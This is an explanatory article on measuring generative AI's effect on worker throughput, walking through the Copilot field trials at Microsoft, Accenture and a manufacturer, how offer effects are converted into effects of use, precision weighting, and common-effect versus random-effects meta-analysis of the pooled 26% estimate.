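# How much generative AI raises worker output: pooled field experiments and their use in estimating enterprise productivity

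## What counts as throughput, and how experiments measure it

Generative AI tools write text or computer code, either on request or as suggestions while a person types. Since 2022, economists and software companies have run experiments to find out how much more work people finish with these tools. Many of these experiments study software developers, partly because developers leave dated records of most of their work, which researchers can count.

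The results look far apart. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found that customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues an hour, revised to 15% in the 2025 journal version. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) found that developers completed 26% more pull requests (bundles of code changes submitted for review) a week. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) found that programmers with an AI tool finished a set exercise 56% faster.

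A manager deciding whether to buy such a tool for 500 developers, or an economist making a forecast, needs to know which of these numbers to expect. They can't just take the middle one, because the numbers are in different units. The 14% is a change in issues per hour, the 26% is a change in pull requests per week, and the 56% is a change in minutes, not output.

### From a line of code to a release

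Suppose a shopping app rejects postcodes that contain a space. Someone describes the problem in the team's tracker, and a developer takes it on. The developer edits the code and saves the edits in steps called commits, each with a short description. Now and then the developer runs a build, which tries to compile the code into a working program. When the fix looks finished, the developer opens a pull request, and colleagues review it by reading the code, commenting and asking for changes. Once they approve, someone merges the change into the main copy of the code. The team later packages this change and many others into a release, a numbered version for users.

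*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) models this chain as a stack of layers, each of which bundles the output of the layer below. Researchers can count output at every layer, but any of these counts can be misleading.

Lines of code are easy to count but probably the worst measure, since an AI tool can write a longer program that does the same job. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, raise this objection and extend it to pull requests, which developers can split without doing more work. The number of commits depends on how often a developer likes to save. Cui and colleagues suggest that builds may have increased in their own results because developers accepted suggestions and compiled the program to see whether it ran. At the review step, researchers can count approvals,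 comments and the hours until the merge, which tell them a little about quality. Releases come closest to what a customer sees, but they are rare. Demirer and colleagues had to drop most developers from their analysis of releases because those developers had released nothing in the eleven weeks before they adopted an AI tool.

Most company experiments measure output in pull requests, as a compromise. Cui and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that convention keeps the size of a pull request fairly stable within one organisation. Between organisations it varies a lot. Before the experiments began, developers in Microsoft's control group completed 0.86 pull requests a week, and those at the consulting firm Accenture completed 0.13. Accenture's developers submit far fewer because each pull request changes a client's live software and has to pass several stages of checking, so the gap doesn't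 show that Microsoft's developers did more than six times the work. For this reason Cui and colleagues report percentage changes within each company. A firm can compare its count with its own past count, but it learns almost nothing from a competitor's.

That defence depends on conventions staying the same, but a new coding tool could change how people divide up their work. If developers with the tool submit smaller pull requests than developers without it, their pull request count rises even if they do no more work, and random assignment does not correct for this.

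### Throughput, time, quality and productivity

Throughput is the amount of work a person finishes in a given time, such as pull requests per developer per week. It doesn't measure the quality, value or cost of the work.

Software teams also use "throughput" in a slightly different sense. DORA, a Google research programme on how teams deliver software, applies it to a whole application. In *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey defines throughput as how many changes reach the live system over a period. Harvey separates it from instability, which covers things like the share of deployments that need an immediate repair. DORA's survey-based *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* reports that AI adoption is associated with both higher delivery throughput and more instability.

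Time per task is how long one piece of work takes. For a person who does nothing else all day, it is the inverse of throughput. In an ordinary job, time per task can fall without throughput rising. A developer who finishes each fix in half the time may spend the saved hours in meetings or reviewing other people's work, and end the week with the same number of fixes.

Economists use "productivity" to mean something broader than throughput. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, which produces the official American figures, defines labour productivity as the value of goods and services produced, adjusted for price changes, divided by hours worked. It also publishes total factor productivity, which divides output by the combined inputs of labour, capital, energy, materials and purchased services. An AI subscription counts as an input in total factor productivity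 but not in labour productivity. If a team merges 26% more pull requests in the same hours, but the additional ones are small tweaks that no customer would pay for, its throughput rises by 26% while its labour productivity stays the same.

The software consultant Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, makes the same distinction, defining productivity as value produced divided by money spent. Shore also argues that features, bugs, pull requests and everything else a software team produces have no standard size, so no count can show that one team is faster than another. A firm can compare a team with itself, but even that comparison breaks down once the count becomes a target. Harvey warns that teams required to hit a number will find ways to hit it.

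### What each kind of study can show

To measure the effect of a tool, a researcher needs to know what the same people would have done without it. Nobody can observe that, so researchers use a comparison group instead. The simplest way to get a good one is to assign people at random. J-PAL's *Why Randomize?*, a short guide from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, explains that with enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, even in respects that nobody can measure, such as personality. Any later difference then comes from the tool or from luck.

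In a laboratory experiment, researchers give everyone the same exercise and randomly assign who gets the tool. Identical work makes completion times directly comparable, but the setting is less realistic. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) sought both comparability and realism by running a laboratory study inside Google. Each of 96 Google engineers used the company's own systems to edit an existing change of ten files and 474 lines, adding a service that records messages from an imaginary product. Engineers with AI features took about 21% less time, with a wide margin of error. Paradis and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to other work, other tools or later years.

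In a randomised field experiment, an employer offers the tool to a random part of its workforce and everyone carries on with their normal job. This comes much nearer to the manager's question, but the researcher has less control and the data are noisy. In the Microsoft data that Cui and colleagues analysed, developers completed no pull requests in about six weeks out of ten, and the spread between developers was larger than the average. That much variation makes an effect of 10% or 20% hard to detect, even with more than a thousand people.

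Some studies mix the designs. In early 2025, Becker and colleagues had experienced open-source developers list real tasks from their own projects. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the tasks were listed before the coin flip, nobody could inflate the result by splitting up the work afterwards. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

An observational comparison sets people who chose to use a tool against similar people who didn't, without random assignment. This makes large samples possible, and Demirer and colleagues could follow more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. But people tend to pick up a tool when they are about to be busy, which makes the tool look better than it is. To reduce this bias, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active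 over the previous 12 weeks and had opened a pull request on the matching date. They took the matched developer's record from one year earlier, since by 2025 an apparent non-user might have been using AI privately. They also ran the same procedure on coding tools that contain no AI and found very small effects, as expected if the method works. This makes the method more believable, but it can't exclude every difference between people who adopt early and people who don't.

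### Three generations of coding tool

The tool matters as much as the study's design, and coding tools have changed a great deal since these studies began. Demirer and colleagues sort them into generations. Autocomplete, which became widely available when GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022, suggests the next lines while the developer types. Interactive agents spread from early 2025. Given a task, they edit several files, run tests and correct their own mistakes while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, which followed within months, work unsupervised on an assigned task and deliver a finished pull request. Products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now work in either way.

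Autocomplete speeds up typing, but the developer still assembles every commit and pull request by hand. With an autonomous agent, a pull request can appear under a developer's name though no person wrote it, and a person still has to review it. Counts of commits and pull requests measured human work tolerably well in 2022, but they now partly count machine work. Both the 26% and the 56% figures come from the autocomplete years.

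### The 2023 Copilot trial, and turning minutes into output

Peng and colleagues, at Microsoft, GitHub and MIT, ran their experiment from 15 May to 20 June 2022, just before Copilot went on general sale. They hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and randomly assigned 45 to a group with Copilot and 50 to a group without it. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, so everyone had a reason to work quickly. The researchers measured how long each programmer took to write a program that passed all twelve automated tests.

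In Peng and colleagues' randomized experiment, programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes that programmers without it took. These averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished, which weakens the comparison a little because those who gave up did not do so at random. The study did not examine code quality.

Peng and colleagues' estimate of 55.8% from the Copilot trial would have been different if they had hired a different 95 people. The standard error estimates how much a result would typically vary across such repeats, and Cochrane, which sets standards for reviews of medical trials, holds that every estimate should come with a measure of this kind. Adding and subtracting about two standard errors (1.96, to be exact) gives the 95% confidence interval. The textbook chapter *Confidence Intervals* explains that, if the assumptions behind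 the calculation hold, intervals built this way contain the true value 95% of the time. For the Copilot trial, the interval runs from 21% to 89%, which implies a standard error of about 17 percentage points. Zero lies well outside this interval, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the result, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

The 55.8% figure is a reduction in time. A programmer who needs 44.2% of the original time completes 1/0.442 = 2.26 times as many tasks an hour, an increase of 126%. The raw times, 161 and 71 minutes, give about the same ratio. Peng and colleagues call the result a "55.8% increase in productivity", which confuses time saved with output gained and, on their own data, understates the gain in tasks per hour by more than half.

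The same arithmetic applies when tasks take longer. If each task takes 19% longer, a worker completes 1/1.19 = 0.84 times as many an hour, or 16% fewer. Becker and colleagues admit in a footnote that calling a change in time a "slowdown" is a mild abuse of language, since the word describes a rate. The distinction hardly matters for small changes but matters a great deal for large ones. At the two ends of the Copilot interval, a 21% time saving means 27% more tasks an hour, and an 89% saving means about nine times as many.

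Converting results to the same scale can also make them more similar. The 21% time saving that Paradis and colleagues measured at Google is equivalent to 27% more tasks an hour, close to the 26% rise in weekly pull requests in the company experiments. The match may be a coincidence, since the tools and the work were different.

The conversion holds only for the hours that people spend on that sort of task. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week on jobs like the web server. If Copilot cuts that time by 55.8%, those jobs take 5.3 hours and the whole week's work takes 33.3. If the developer fills the spare time with the same mix of work, weekly output rises by about 20%, compared with the 126% gain on the web server exercise alone.

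Participants in the trial by Peng and colleagues used a 2022 autocomplete tool, long since replaced, on a small self-contained exercise, so a company buying coding agents today can't use the 56% figure to estimate its own gain. The trial now matters mainly as one of the early studies that later researchers included in their averages.

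## Estimating the effect inside one company

The 26% rise in weekly pull requests is an average over three trials, each inside one company. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, to some developers earlier than to others. The companies ran the trials to decide how widely to adopt the tool. Cui and colleagues received the data afterwards, and two of the six researchers work at Microsoft, which owns Copilot. Each company designed its trial to suit its own business, and the differences in design greatly affect how much anyone can learn from the results.

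### How the three trials ran

Microsoft's experiment started first, in September 2022, with 1,746 developers, most of them in the United States. The company randomly chose about half to receive Copilot. It randomized 616 developers individually and the other 1,130 by team, so that all or none of a team's roughly six members got the tool. Teammates tend to have busy and quiet weeks together, so a team of six provides less information than six unrelated people, and the standard errors have to account for this.

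The chosen developers received an email that described Copilot as a way to be more productive and invited them to sign up. After two weeks, take-up (the share of people offered a tool who use it) was 8.5%. Microsoft sent reminders on 15 and 28 February 2023, and within two weeks take-up reached 42.5%. By then people had heard of AI coding tools, and developers in the control group were asking for Copilot, some because their teams were building AI products. So Microsoft opened access to everyone that spring, earlier than planned. The trial therefore ran for more than five months with few people using the tool, and for a couple of months at most with a large difference between the groups.

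Accenture started in late July 2023 with 320 developers in Southeast Asia, drew lots person by person, and offered Copilot to 61.3% of them. It also pushed harder. Besides the email, there was a voluntary online training session, and Accenture asked managers to encourage their teams to use the tool. Take-up levelled off at a little over 60% within two months. The trial lasted the planned five months, until the control group got access in December. (An earlier trial at Accenture fell apart when the company laid off 42% of the participants.)

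According to the trial registry entry that Cui and colleagues filed, the manufacturer split 432 teams, with 3,054 developers in total, into six waves and invited one wave each week in September and October 2023. It therefore had no lasting control group. The only comparison available is between teams already invited and teams still waiting, and after six weeks every team had been invited. The manufacturer's data also cover only pull requests, not commits or builds.

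In all three companies, 30% to 40% of developers never tried Copilot, though it was free to them and worked inside the software they already used.

### The effect of the offer and the effect of use

The simplest estimate compares everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they ever opened it. Economists call this the intent-to-treat effect, meaning the effect of the offer. Comparing users with non-users instead would not be a randomized comparison.

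Cui and colleagues estimate the effect of offering developers Copilot from the weeks before the control groups adopted it in large numbers, the first 29 weeks at Microsoft and the first 21 at Accenture. Microsoft developers who were offered Copilot completed 3.91% more pull requests than those who were not (standard error 3.83). At Accenture the difference was 9.41% (standard error 9.65).

These numbers understate what Copilot does for someone who uses it, because they average in all the people who ignored the email. Suppose 1,000 developers would each complete one pull request a week without an offer. With the offer, at Microsoft's rate, they complete about 1,039. If the offer led 176 of them to use Copilot and changed nothing for the other 824, then those 176 people produced all 39 of the additional pull requests, which is 0.22 each, or 22%. The general rule is:

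effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ gap in use

The effect of use, which economists call the local average treatment effect, is the effect of the offer divided by the gap in use. The gap is the share of the offered group who use the tool minus the share of the control group who do. Cui and colleagues report an effect of use of 22.19% at Microsoft and 18.65% at Accenture. Dividing the effect of the offer by the effect of use gives the gap in each trial, which was about 18 percentage points at Microsoft (3.91/22.19) and about 50 at Accenture (9.41/18.65).

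The 18% gap is an average over all 29 weeks, so it can be much lower than the 44.2% of Microsoft's offered group who had adopted Copilot by week 29. For example, if take-up were 10% for 23 weeks and 43% for the last six, the average would be 17%.

Dividing by the gap in take-up adds no evidence, because it scales up the standard error along with the estimate. At Microsoft the standard error rises from 3.83 to 22.02, and the estimate is about one standard error from zero both before and after. A small trial with good take-up can therefore give a more precise estimate than a large one with poor take-up. Accenture had about a fifth as many developers as Microsoft, yet its standard error for the effect of use was smaller, at 18.96.

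There is a formula for this. Coussens and Spiess (2021), in *Improving Inference from Simple Instruments through Compliance Estimation*, consider the simple case where the tool has the same effect on everyone and the random variation is the same for everyone. The variance of the estimated effect of use, which is the square of its standard error, is then

σ² / (N × p(1 − p) × α²)

where σ² is the random variation in output, N the number of people, p the share who get the offer and α the gap in use. The gap enters squared. Halving it does as much damage as losing three quarters of the participants. After Cui and colleagues removed participants who were not software developers, people who changed organisation and one early user, Microsoft had 1,521 developers left. With a gap of 17.6%, they are worth about as much as 47 developers in a trial where everyone with an offer used the tool and nobody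 else did. Accenture's remaining 316 developers are worth about 80.

### What the division assumes

Three things have to hold before the ratio measures the effect of use.

The offer must be random, and in these trials it was. Before the trials began, the two groups at each company completed nearly the same number of pull requests. Chance still left some differences. At Accenture, the developers who later got Copilot had been making 3.64 commits a week, against 2.56 in the control group. At Microsoft, 61% of the offered group were junior, against 55% of the control group.

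The offer must also change output only by getting people to use the tool, which is harder to be sure of. At Accenture, developers with an offer could also attend training, and their managers were paying attention to how the team worked. If either led people to submit more pull requests, the ratio would overstate Copilot's effect. This is less of a concern at Microsoft, which sent plain emails.

Lastly, the offer must not discourage anyone from using Copilot. If some developers would have used it on their own but refused it once their employer started promoting it, the ratio would subtract their effect from everyone else's. This probably happened rarely. Ten people in Microsoft's control group used Copilot before they were supposed to, but that only shrinks the gap between the groups.

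Cui and colleagues count a developer as a user from the first time they use Copilot, even if they stop the next day. For the early part of the Microsoft trial, they had no detailed usage data, so they counted developers as users once they signed up. Their estimate of the effect of using Copilot is therefore closer to the effect of having tried it.

A much larger trial with office workers shows how much the estimated effect can depend on the definition of use. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months. Half were offered Microsoft 365 Copilot, a different product that summarises and drafts emails, documents and meeting notes. Those offered it spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. The study counted as users only workers who opened the tool in at least half of the weeks, and estimated that they saved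 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of the time the average worker in the study had spent on email. But more than 90% of the offered group used the tool at least once. If a single use had counted, as it does for the developers, the estimated saving per user would have been only about 1.4 hours.

The stricter definition also has a drawback, because it counts a worker who opened Copilot in 40% of weeks as a non-user. Dividing the offer's effect by the smaller gap then attributes any hours that worker saved to the regular users. So 3.6 hours is probably too high as the saving for a regular user, and 1.4 hours is too low for anyone who uses the tool every week. Anyone who quotes an effect of use should also give the definition of use.

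### Whose effect it is

The ratio estimates the effect only for people who used the tool because of the offer, leaving out those who would never use it and those who would have used it anyway. Cui and colleagues give reasons why it could be higher or lower than the average effect. Junior developers may be more likely to read company emails, and so to respond to the offer, and may also gain the most from the tool, which would make the ratio higher than the average effect. Alternatively, the people who respond may write less code and so have less to gain, which would make it lower.

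How a company makes the offer affects who these people are. Microsoft developers received only a few emails, so they could choose Copilot because they expected it to help. At Accenture, some may have signed up to please a manager. Cui and colleagues suggest this difference as one reason the estimated effect of use was higher at Microsoft.

The percentages are shares of the average control developer's output before the trial, which at Microsoft was 0.86 pull requests a week. The persuaded developers may not be average. A 22% effect means about 0.19 additional pull requests a week, which is a 38% increase for someone who used to complete half a pull request a week.

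The effect of the offer is the gain a manager can expect from buying the tool and letting workers decide whether to use it. In the early weeks of Microsoft's experiment it was roughly 4%, with zero well within the margin of error. That estimate is out of date because it depends on the low take-up of late 2022. Cui and colleagues advise against forecasting with early adoption rates for this reason, and think the effect of use may be the better guide now that most developers use such tools.

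### Using all the weeks, and weighting them

Cutting the data off at week 29 wastes a lot of it. Microsoft's records continue to April 2024, and in January 2024 take-up was still higher in the offered group (75.6%) than in the old control group (64.0%), so the later weeks still say a little about Copilot's effect. For their main estimates, Cui and colleagues use all of the weeks in a regression:

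yᵢₜ = βDᵢₜ + μᵢ + γₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of pull requests that developer i completes in week t. Dᵢₜ is 1 from the week the developer first uses Copilot and 0 before that, so β is the effect of use. μᵢ is a separate constant for each developer, which removes lasting differences between people, such as the uneven commit counts at Accenture. γₜ is a separate constant for each week, so that Christmas isn't mistaken for an effect of AI. εᵢₜ is the remaining random variation.

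Fitting this equation directly would bring back the problem of people choosing when to use the tool. The instrumental variables method avoids this by first predicting each developer's use from the random assignment alone, then relating output to the predicted use. With one offer and one tool, this is the same division as before, with developer and week controls added.

Some weeks are more informative than others. In a week when both groups use Copilot equally, any difference in their output is due to chance, so it adds noise to the fraction's numerator and nothing to its denominator. Cui and colleagues therefore weight each week by that week's gap in use, adapting Coussens and Spiess's idea of giving more weight to people whom the offer is likely to sway.

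Weighting by the gap makes the pooled estimate more precise. A single week with gap g gives an estimate equal to that week's offer effect divided by g, with a standard error proportional to 1/g. The most precise average weights each estimate by one over its squared standard error, which is proportional to g². An ordinary instrumental-variables regression already weights each week's estimate by roughly g, so weighting the data by g once more brings the weight to roughly g². At Microsoft the gap was about 8% two weeks into the trial, in September, and about 42% in March 2023, so a week in March counts more than 25 times as much as a week in September.

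This halves the standard error at Microsoft and also changes the estimate a great deal. The table gives every version of the estimate for pull requests, in per cent, with standard errors in brackets. The estimates in the last column do not use the random assignment.

| Company | Trial, weighted by gap | Trial, unweighted | Non-experimental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27.4 (12.9) | 10.5 (24.8) | 7.6 (2.5) |
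| Accenture | 17.9 (18.7) | 16.0 (21.3) | 52.7 (9.5) |
| Manufacturer | 54.0 (42.6) | 54.0 (42.6) | 1.7 (2.5) |

Among the trial estimates, only the weighted figure for Microsoft is statistically distinguishable from zero. *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, an early preview of the project that covered only Microsoft and Accenture, reported estimates of 12.92% to 21.83% at Microsoft and 7.51% to 8.69% at Accenture. These reached significance only with heavier weights on weeks with a larger gap.

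The weights come from data on who used Copilot, not data on output, so nobody could have tuned them week by week to produce a gain. But the companies did not register an analysis plan before the trials, and Cui and colleagues entered the study in the public registry only in October 2024. Since one reasonable method gives 10.5% and another gives 27.4%, it would be reassuring to know that the method was chosen in advance.

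If the tool's effect is the same every week, weighting only reduces noise. If the effect varies, the weighted figure is an average that leans towards the heavily weighted cases, as Coussens and Spiess point out for people. Microsoft's 27.4% mainly reflects the spring of 2023 and developers who signed up after the second or third email. Demirer and colleagues believe that GitHub first updated the model behind Copilot in February 2023, just before those weeks, though the update was modest.

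### Why the estimates are so noisy

The 95% confidence interval for Copilot's effect runs from about 2% to 53% at Microsoft, from −19% to 55% at Accenture, and from −30% to 138% at the manufacturer. None of the three companies could have told from its own trial whether Copilot helped modestly or hugely, and Accenture and the manufacturer could not have ruled out that it did harm.

Low take-up is one cause. The other is that weekly pull request counts are mostly zero, with occasional extreme values. Developers completed at least one pull request in 37% of weeks at Microsoft, 34% at the manufacturer and only 13% at Accenture. The average Accenture developer finishes one about every eight weeks, so an 18% rise is roughly one additional pull request per developer per year, and the trial lasted only five months. One Microsoft developer has 892 pull requests in a single week, presumably generated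 by a script. Cui and colleagues cap the counts at the 95th percentile to keep such weeks from dominating the results.

The other measures of output help only somewhat. Commits rose by 18% at Microsoft (standard error 11) and fell by 4% at Accenture (standard error 22). Builds rose by 23% at Microsoft (standard error 14) and by 92% at Accenture (standard error 27). The Accenture increase in builds is so large that it probably reflects a change in how people worked more than in how much they finished.

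The trials also can't show whether developers get better with practice. The earliest users at Microsoft and Accenture had months to learn, and the weighted estimates for the first three months after adoption and for later months both round to 32%, but each has a standard error of around 20 points.

### The non-experimental estimates

Cui and colleagues also fit their regression directly, using difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in developers' output after they first use Copilot with the change in others' output over the same weeks. It relies on developers' own choices about using Copilot instead of random assignment, and it is far more precise. The pooled estimate is only 6.24%, with a standard error of 1.72, compared with 26.08% from the trials.

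The difference could just about be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the pooled trial estimate starts at 5.9%, slightly below the non-experimental estimate of 6.24%. Within each company, the two estimates are also less than two standard errors apart, and neither method is consistently higher. The non-experimental estimate is much lower than the trial estimate at Microsoft and the manufacturer, but about three times as high at Accenture.

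If the difference is real, one explanation is that the methods describe different people. The non-experimental estimate covers everyone who took up Copilot, including Microsoft's control group once it got access, while the trial estimate covers people who took it up because of the offer. Cui and colleagues interpret their results this way. The people persuaded by the offer would have gained more than the typical user at Microsoft and less at Accenture. This interpretation also assumes that users and non-users would have followed the same trend without Copilot.

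That assumption is doubtful because people tend to pick up a tool when they are about to be busy. This might explain the 53% estimate at Accenture, but the estimate also depends on the statistical model. It dropped to 23% when Cui and colleagues used a Poisson model, which suits counts with many zeros.

Busy spells can't explain the low estimates at Microsoft and the manufacturer, because they push estimates up. Unseen AI use might explain them. A developer who hasn't signed up for Copilot but pastes code into ChatGPT, which came out three months into the Microsoft trial, makes the comparison group look more productive. This would lower the trial estimates too, if the control group did it more than the offered group. Different start dates may also matter, because early starters serve as part of the comparison for late starters. If the early starters are still improving, the late starters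 look worse than they are. Dillon and colleagues mention this problem and avoid it by comparing only offered and control workers in the same firm. The developers' non-experimental results show some sign of improvement with time, from 2% in the first three months of use to 11% afterwards.

The best outside check is the later GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, which found that developers who adopted Copilot in 2022 made 36% more commits. They call this consistent with the trials, and it does lie within the wide interval around the 18% at Microsoft. But the two numbers are different kinds of average. Demirer and colleagues calculate a percentage change for each developer and average those, so going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. The trials divide the average gain by average output, so that one extra commit has little effect on the result when a colleague makes a hundred.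 Among the most active quarter of developers in the GitHub data, the increase was 21%, much closer to Microsoft's figure.

The small standard error on the 6.24% estimate is limited reassurance, because it measures sampling error and not bias from people choosing when to start using Copilot. The trial estimates avoid that bias but are too imprecise to distinguish a small effect from a large one. Based on both, it seems reasonable to believe that Copilot raised the number of pull requests at Microsoft, and to guess that the true effect was in the lower half of the interval from 2% to 53%.

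### Did the code get worse?

More pull requests would be of little benefit if their quality fell. Nobody outside the companies could read the code, so Cui and colleagues used records from the review process to assess quality.

At Microsoft, the approval rate for pull requests, which is the number of approvals divided by the number of reviewers, rose by 9.9% (standard error 3.3), from a base of 0.60 to about 0.66. None of the other five measures changed clearly. Pull requests were 7% more likely to get at least one approval and took 7% less time to merge, but they also received 23% more comments. The standard errors for merge time and comments are 25 points or more.

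The approval result is encouraging but uncertain. It was the only clear result out of six, which makes it weaker evidence than if it had been the only one tested. The approval rate can also be measured only in weeks when a developer submitted a pull request, and Copilot may have changed which weeks those were. And if developers with Copilot submitted smaller pull requests, reviewers could approve more of them without the code being any better.

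At Accenture, the build success rate, the share of builds that compile, fell by 17.4% (standard error 7.1), which means a drop from the control group's starting rate of 51% to about 42%. At Microsoft the rate hardly changed (−1.3%, standard error 4.2). Developers lose little when a build fails, and if Accenture's developers were compiling by trial and error, that would explain both the failures and the near doubling of builds. The build data don't show whether bad code reached clients.

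GitHub, which sells Copilot, published more favourable results. Its *Research* (2024), a blog post about a randomised trial at Accenture, reports 8.69% more pull requests, a 15% higher merge rate and 84% more successful builds. GitHub took the last figure as a sign of higher quality. The post doesn't say which of Accenture's trials it describes, and the 8.69% matches the upper Accenture figure in the researchers' early preview. But the results of the trial from July 2023 show how a count of successful builds can mislead. If the number of builds rises by 92% and the success rate falls by 17%, about 59% more builds succeed (1.92 × 0.83 = 1.59), but far more also fail. For example, 100 builds with 49 failures would become 192 builds with about 111 failures.

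## Combining three company experiments into one number

None of the three Copilot trials could measure the tool's effect well by itself, so Cui and colleagues combined them using meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average of several studies' results. Their pooled estimate of 26.08% is calculated from six published numbers, so readers can check it with a calculator.

### Weighting by precision

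A simple average would treat the three trials as equally informative, though the manufacturer's standard error is more than three times Microsoft's. Cui and colleagues instead weight each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard error (SE):

pooled estimate = Σ(estimate ÷ SE²) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ SE²)

| Company | Effect on pull requests (%) | Standard error | 1 ÷ SE² | Share of weight | Points contributed |
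|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27.38 | 12.88 | 0.00603 | 64% | 17.50 |
| Accenture | 17.94 | 18.72 | 0.00285 | 30% | 5.43 |
| Manufacturer | 54.03 | 42.63 | 0.00055 | 6% | 3.15 |
| Total | | | 0.00943 | 100% | 26.08 |

The standard error of the pooled estimate is one divided by the square root of the total in the fourth column, 1/√0.00943 = 10.3. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 6% to 46%.

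*Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, explains that these weights make the pooled estimate as precise as possible. Equal weights would give 33% with a standard error of 16, and weights proportional to the number of developers would give 43% with a standard error of 27. Both are legitimate averages of the same three results, but they are less precise.

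The weights depend little on the size of the trials. The manufacturer had 3,030 of the 4,867 developers but gets 6% of the weight, because its rollout left only a few weeks in which some teams had Copilot and others didn't. Accenture had 316 developers and gets five times that weight. Because 94% of the weight comes from 1,837 developers at two companies, the total of 4,867 makes the result sound firmer than it is.

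Cui and colleagues estimated the effect at each company separately instead of running one regression on all the developers, because the manufacturer's staggered rollout doesn't combine easily with the split into offered and control groups at the other two companies. A merged regression would also produce a single effect in pull requests per week, which wouldn't describe all three companies well. The separate estimates are about 0.24 additional pull requests a week at Microsoft, 0.02 at Accenture and 0.39 at the manufacturer. Converting each estimate to a percentage of that company's usual output before averaging avoids this problem.

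### Testing whether the companies differ

The simplest way to interpret 26.08% is that Copilot has one true effect, the same in every company, and that the three estimates differ only by chance. This is the common-effect model. (Many papers call it the "fixed-effect" model, which is easy to confuse with the fixed effects for developers and weeks in a regression.)

The true effects are unlikely to be identical at the three companies. According to Cui and colleagues, most Microsoft developers maintain long-lived products and cloud services, while Accenture's developers work on projects for clients in many industries. They probably make more use of less common programming languages, for which Copilot had less training data. Developers at a large manufacturer typically write software for hardware and assembly lines. The companies also promoted Copilot differently, so the developers they persuaded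 to use it differ too.

Statisticians test for such differences with Cochran's Q, which adds up how far each estimate lies from the pooled one, relative to its own standard error:

Q = Σ (estimate − pooled estimate)² ÷ SE²

For pull requests, Microsoft contributes 0.01, Accenture 0.19 and the manufacturer 0.43, so Q is about 0.63. If the true effect were the same at all three companies, Q would average 2, its degrees of freedom (the number of studies minus one). Chance alone would produce a Q of 0.63 or more about 73% of the time, so the estimates are closer together than chance would usually make them. Cui and colleagues write in their published abstract that "results vary across experiments". The estimates do vary, but that is not evidence that the true effects differ.

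The nonsignificant Q test is not evidence that the true effects are equal. Deeks and colleagues warn that the test has little power when studies are few or small, and here they are few and noisy. Suppose true effects across companies average 26% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so that one company in six gains less than 6% and one in six gains more than 46%. That variation would matter a great deal to a manager. Noma and Schwarzer (2026) give the exact distribution of Q for cases like this in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*. Under that distribution, three trials with these standard errors would give a statistically significant Q only about one time in five.

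The same distribution gives a 95% confidence interval of zero to about 80 percentage points for the standard deviation of the true effects across trials, so the results are compatible with anything from identical effects to very large differences.

### Builds, where the two models disagree

Cui and colleagues have data on builds from only two companies. Copilot raised builds by 23.19% at Microsoft (standard error 14.20) and by 92.40% at Accenture (standard error 26.78). If the true effect were the same at both companies, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (Cochran's Q = 5.2, 1 degree of freedom).

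The published pooled estimate for builds is 38.38%, with a standard error of 12.55. It uses the same precision weights as before, 78% for Microsoft and 22% for Accenture. If the true effects at the two companies differ, 38% may not be the effect at either one. Deeks and colleagues caution that a common-effect average may not match the actual effect in any population.

The random-effects model allows the true effect to differ between companies. It treats each company's true effect as a draw from a distribution, usually normal, and estimates that distribution's mean and variance. The variance is called the between-study variance and written τ², and its square root, τ, is the standard deviation of the true effects.

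With two studies, τ² can be calculated from the difference between their estimates, which is 69.21 percentage points, or 4,790 when squared. If the true effects were the same, the squared difference would average 14.20² + 26.78² = 919. The remaining 3,871 reflects real differences between the companies. Both companies' true effects vary around the average, so each accounts for half of it. That makes τ² about 1,936 and τ about 44 percentage points.

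The model then adds τ² to each squared standard error before computing the weights:

weight = 1 ÷ (SE² + τ²)

Microsoft's share falls from 78% to 55%, and Accenture's rises from 22% to 45%. The average becomes 54%, with a standard error of 34 percentage points and a 95% interval from −13% to 121%.

The weights change because the two models make different assumptions about whether Copilot's effect varies between companies. If Copilot has one true effect, both trials measure it, and the more precise one should get most of the weight. If the effect varies, each trial is one observation from a range of possible company effects, and a very precise measurement at Microsoft provides little information about the effect at Accenture. Adding developers to the trials would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because even if both companies had measured their own effects perfectly, a τ of 44 would leave a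 standard error of 44/√2 = 31 on the pooled estimate.

The 38% summarizes the results of these two trials, weighted towards the more precise one, while the 54% estimates the average across companies like these. Analysts often use the common-effect model where it doesn't fit. In *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, Riley, Higgins and Deeks examined 31 Cochrane reviews that did not use a random-effects model and found potentially moderate or large differences between studies in 26 of them. Using a common-effect model when studies differ like this makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

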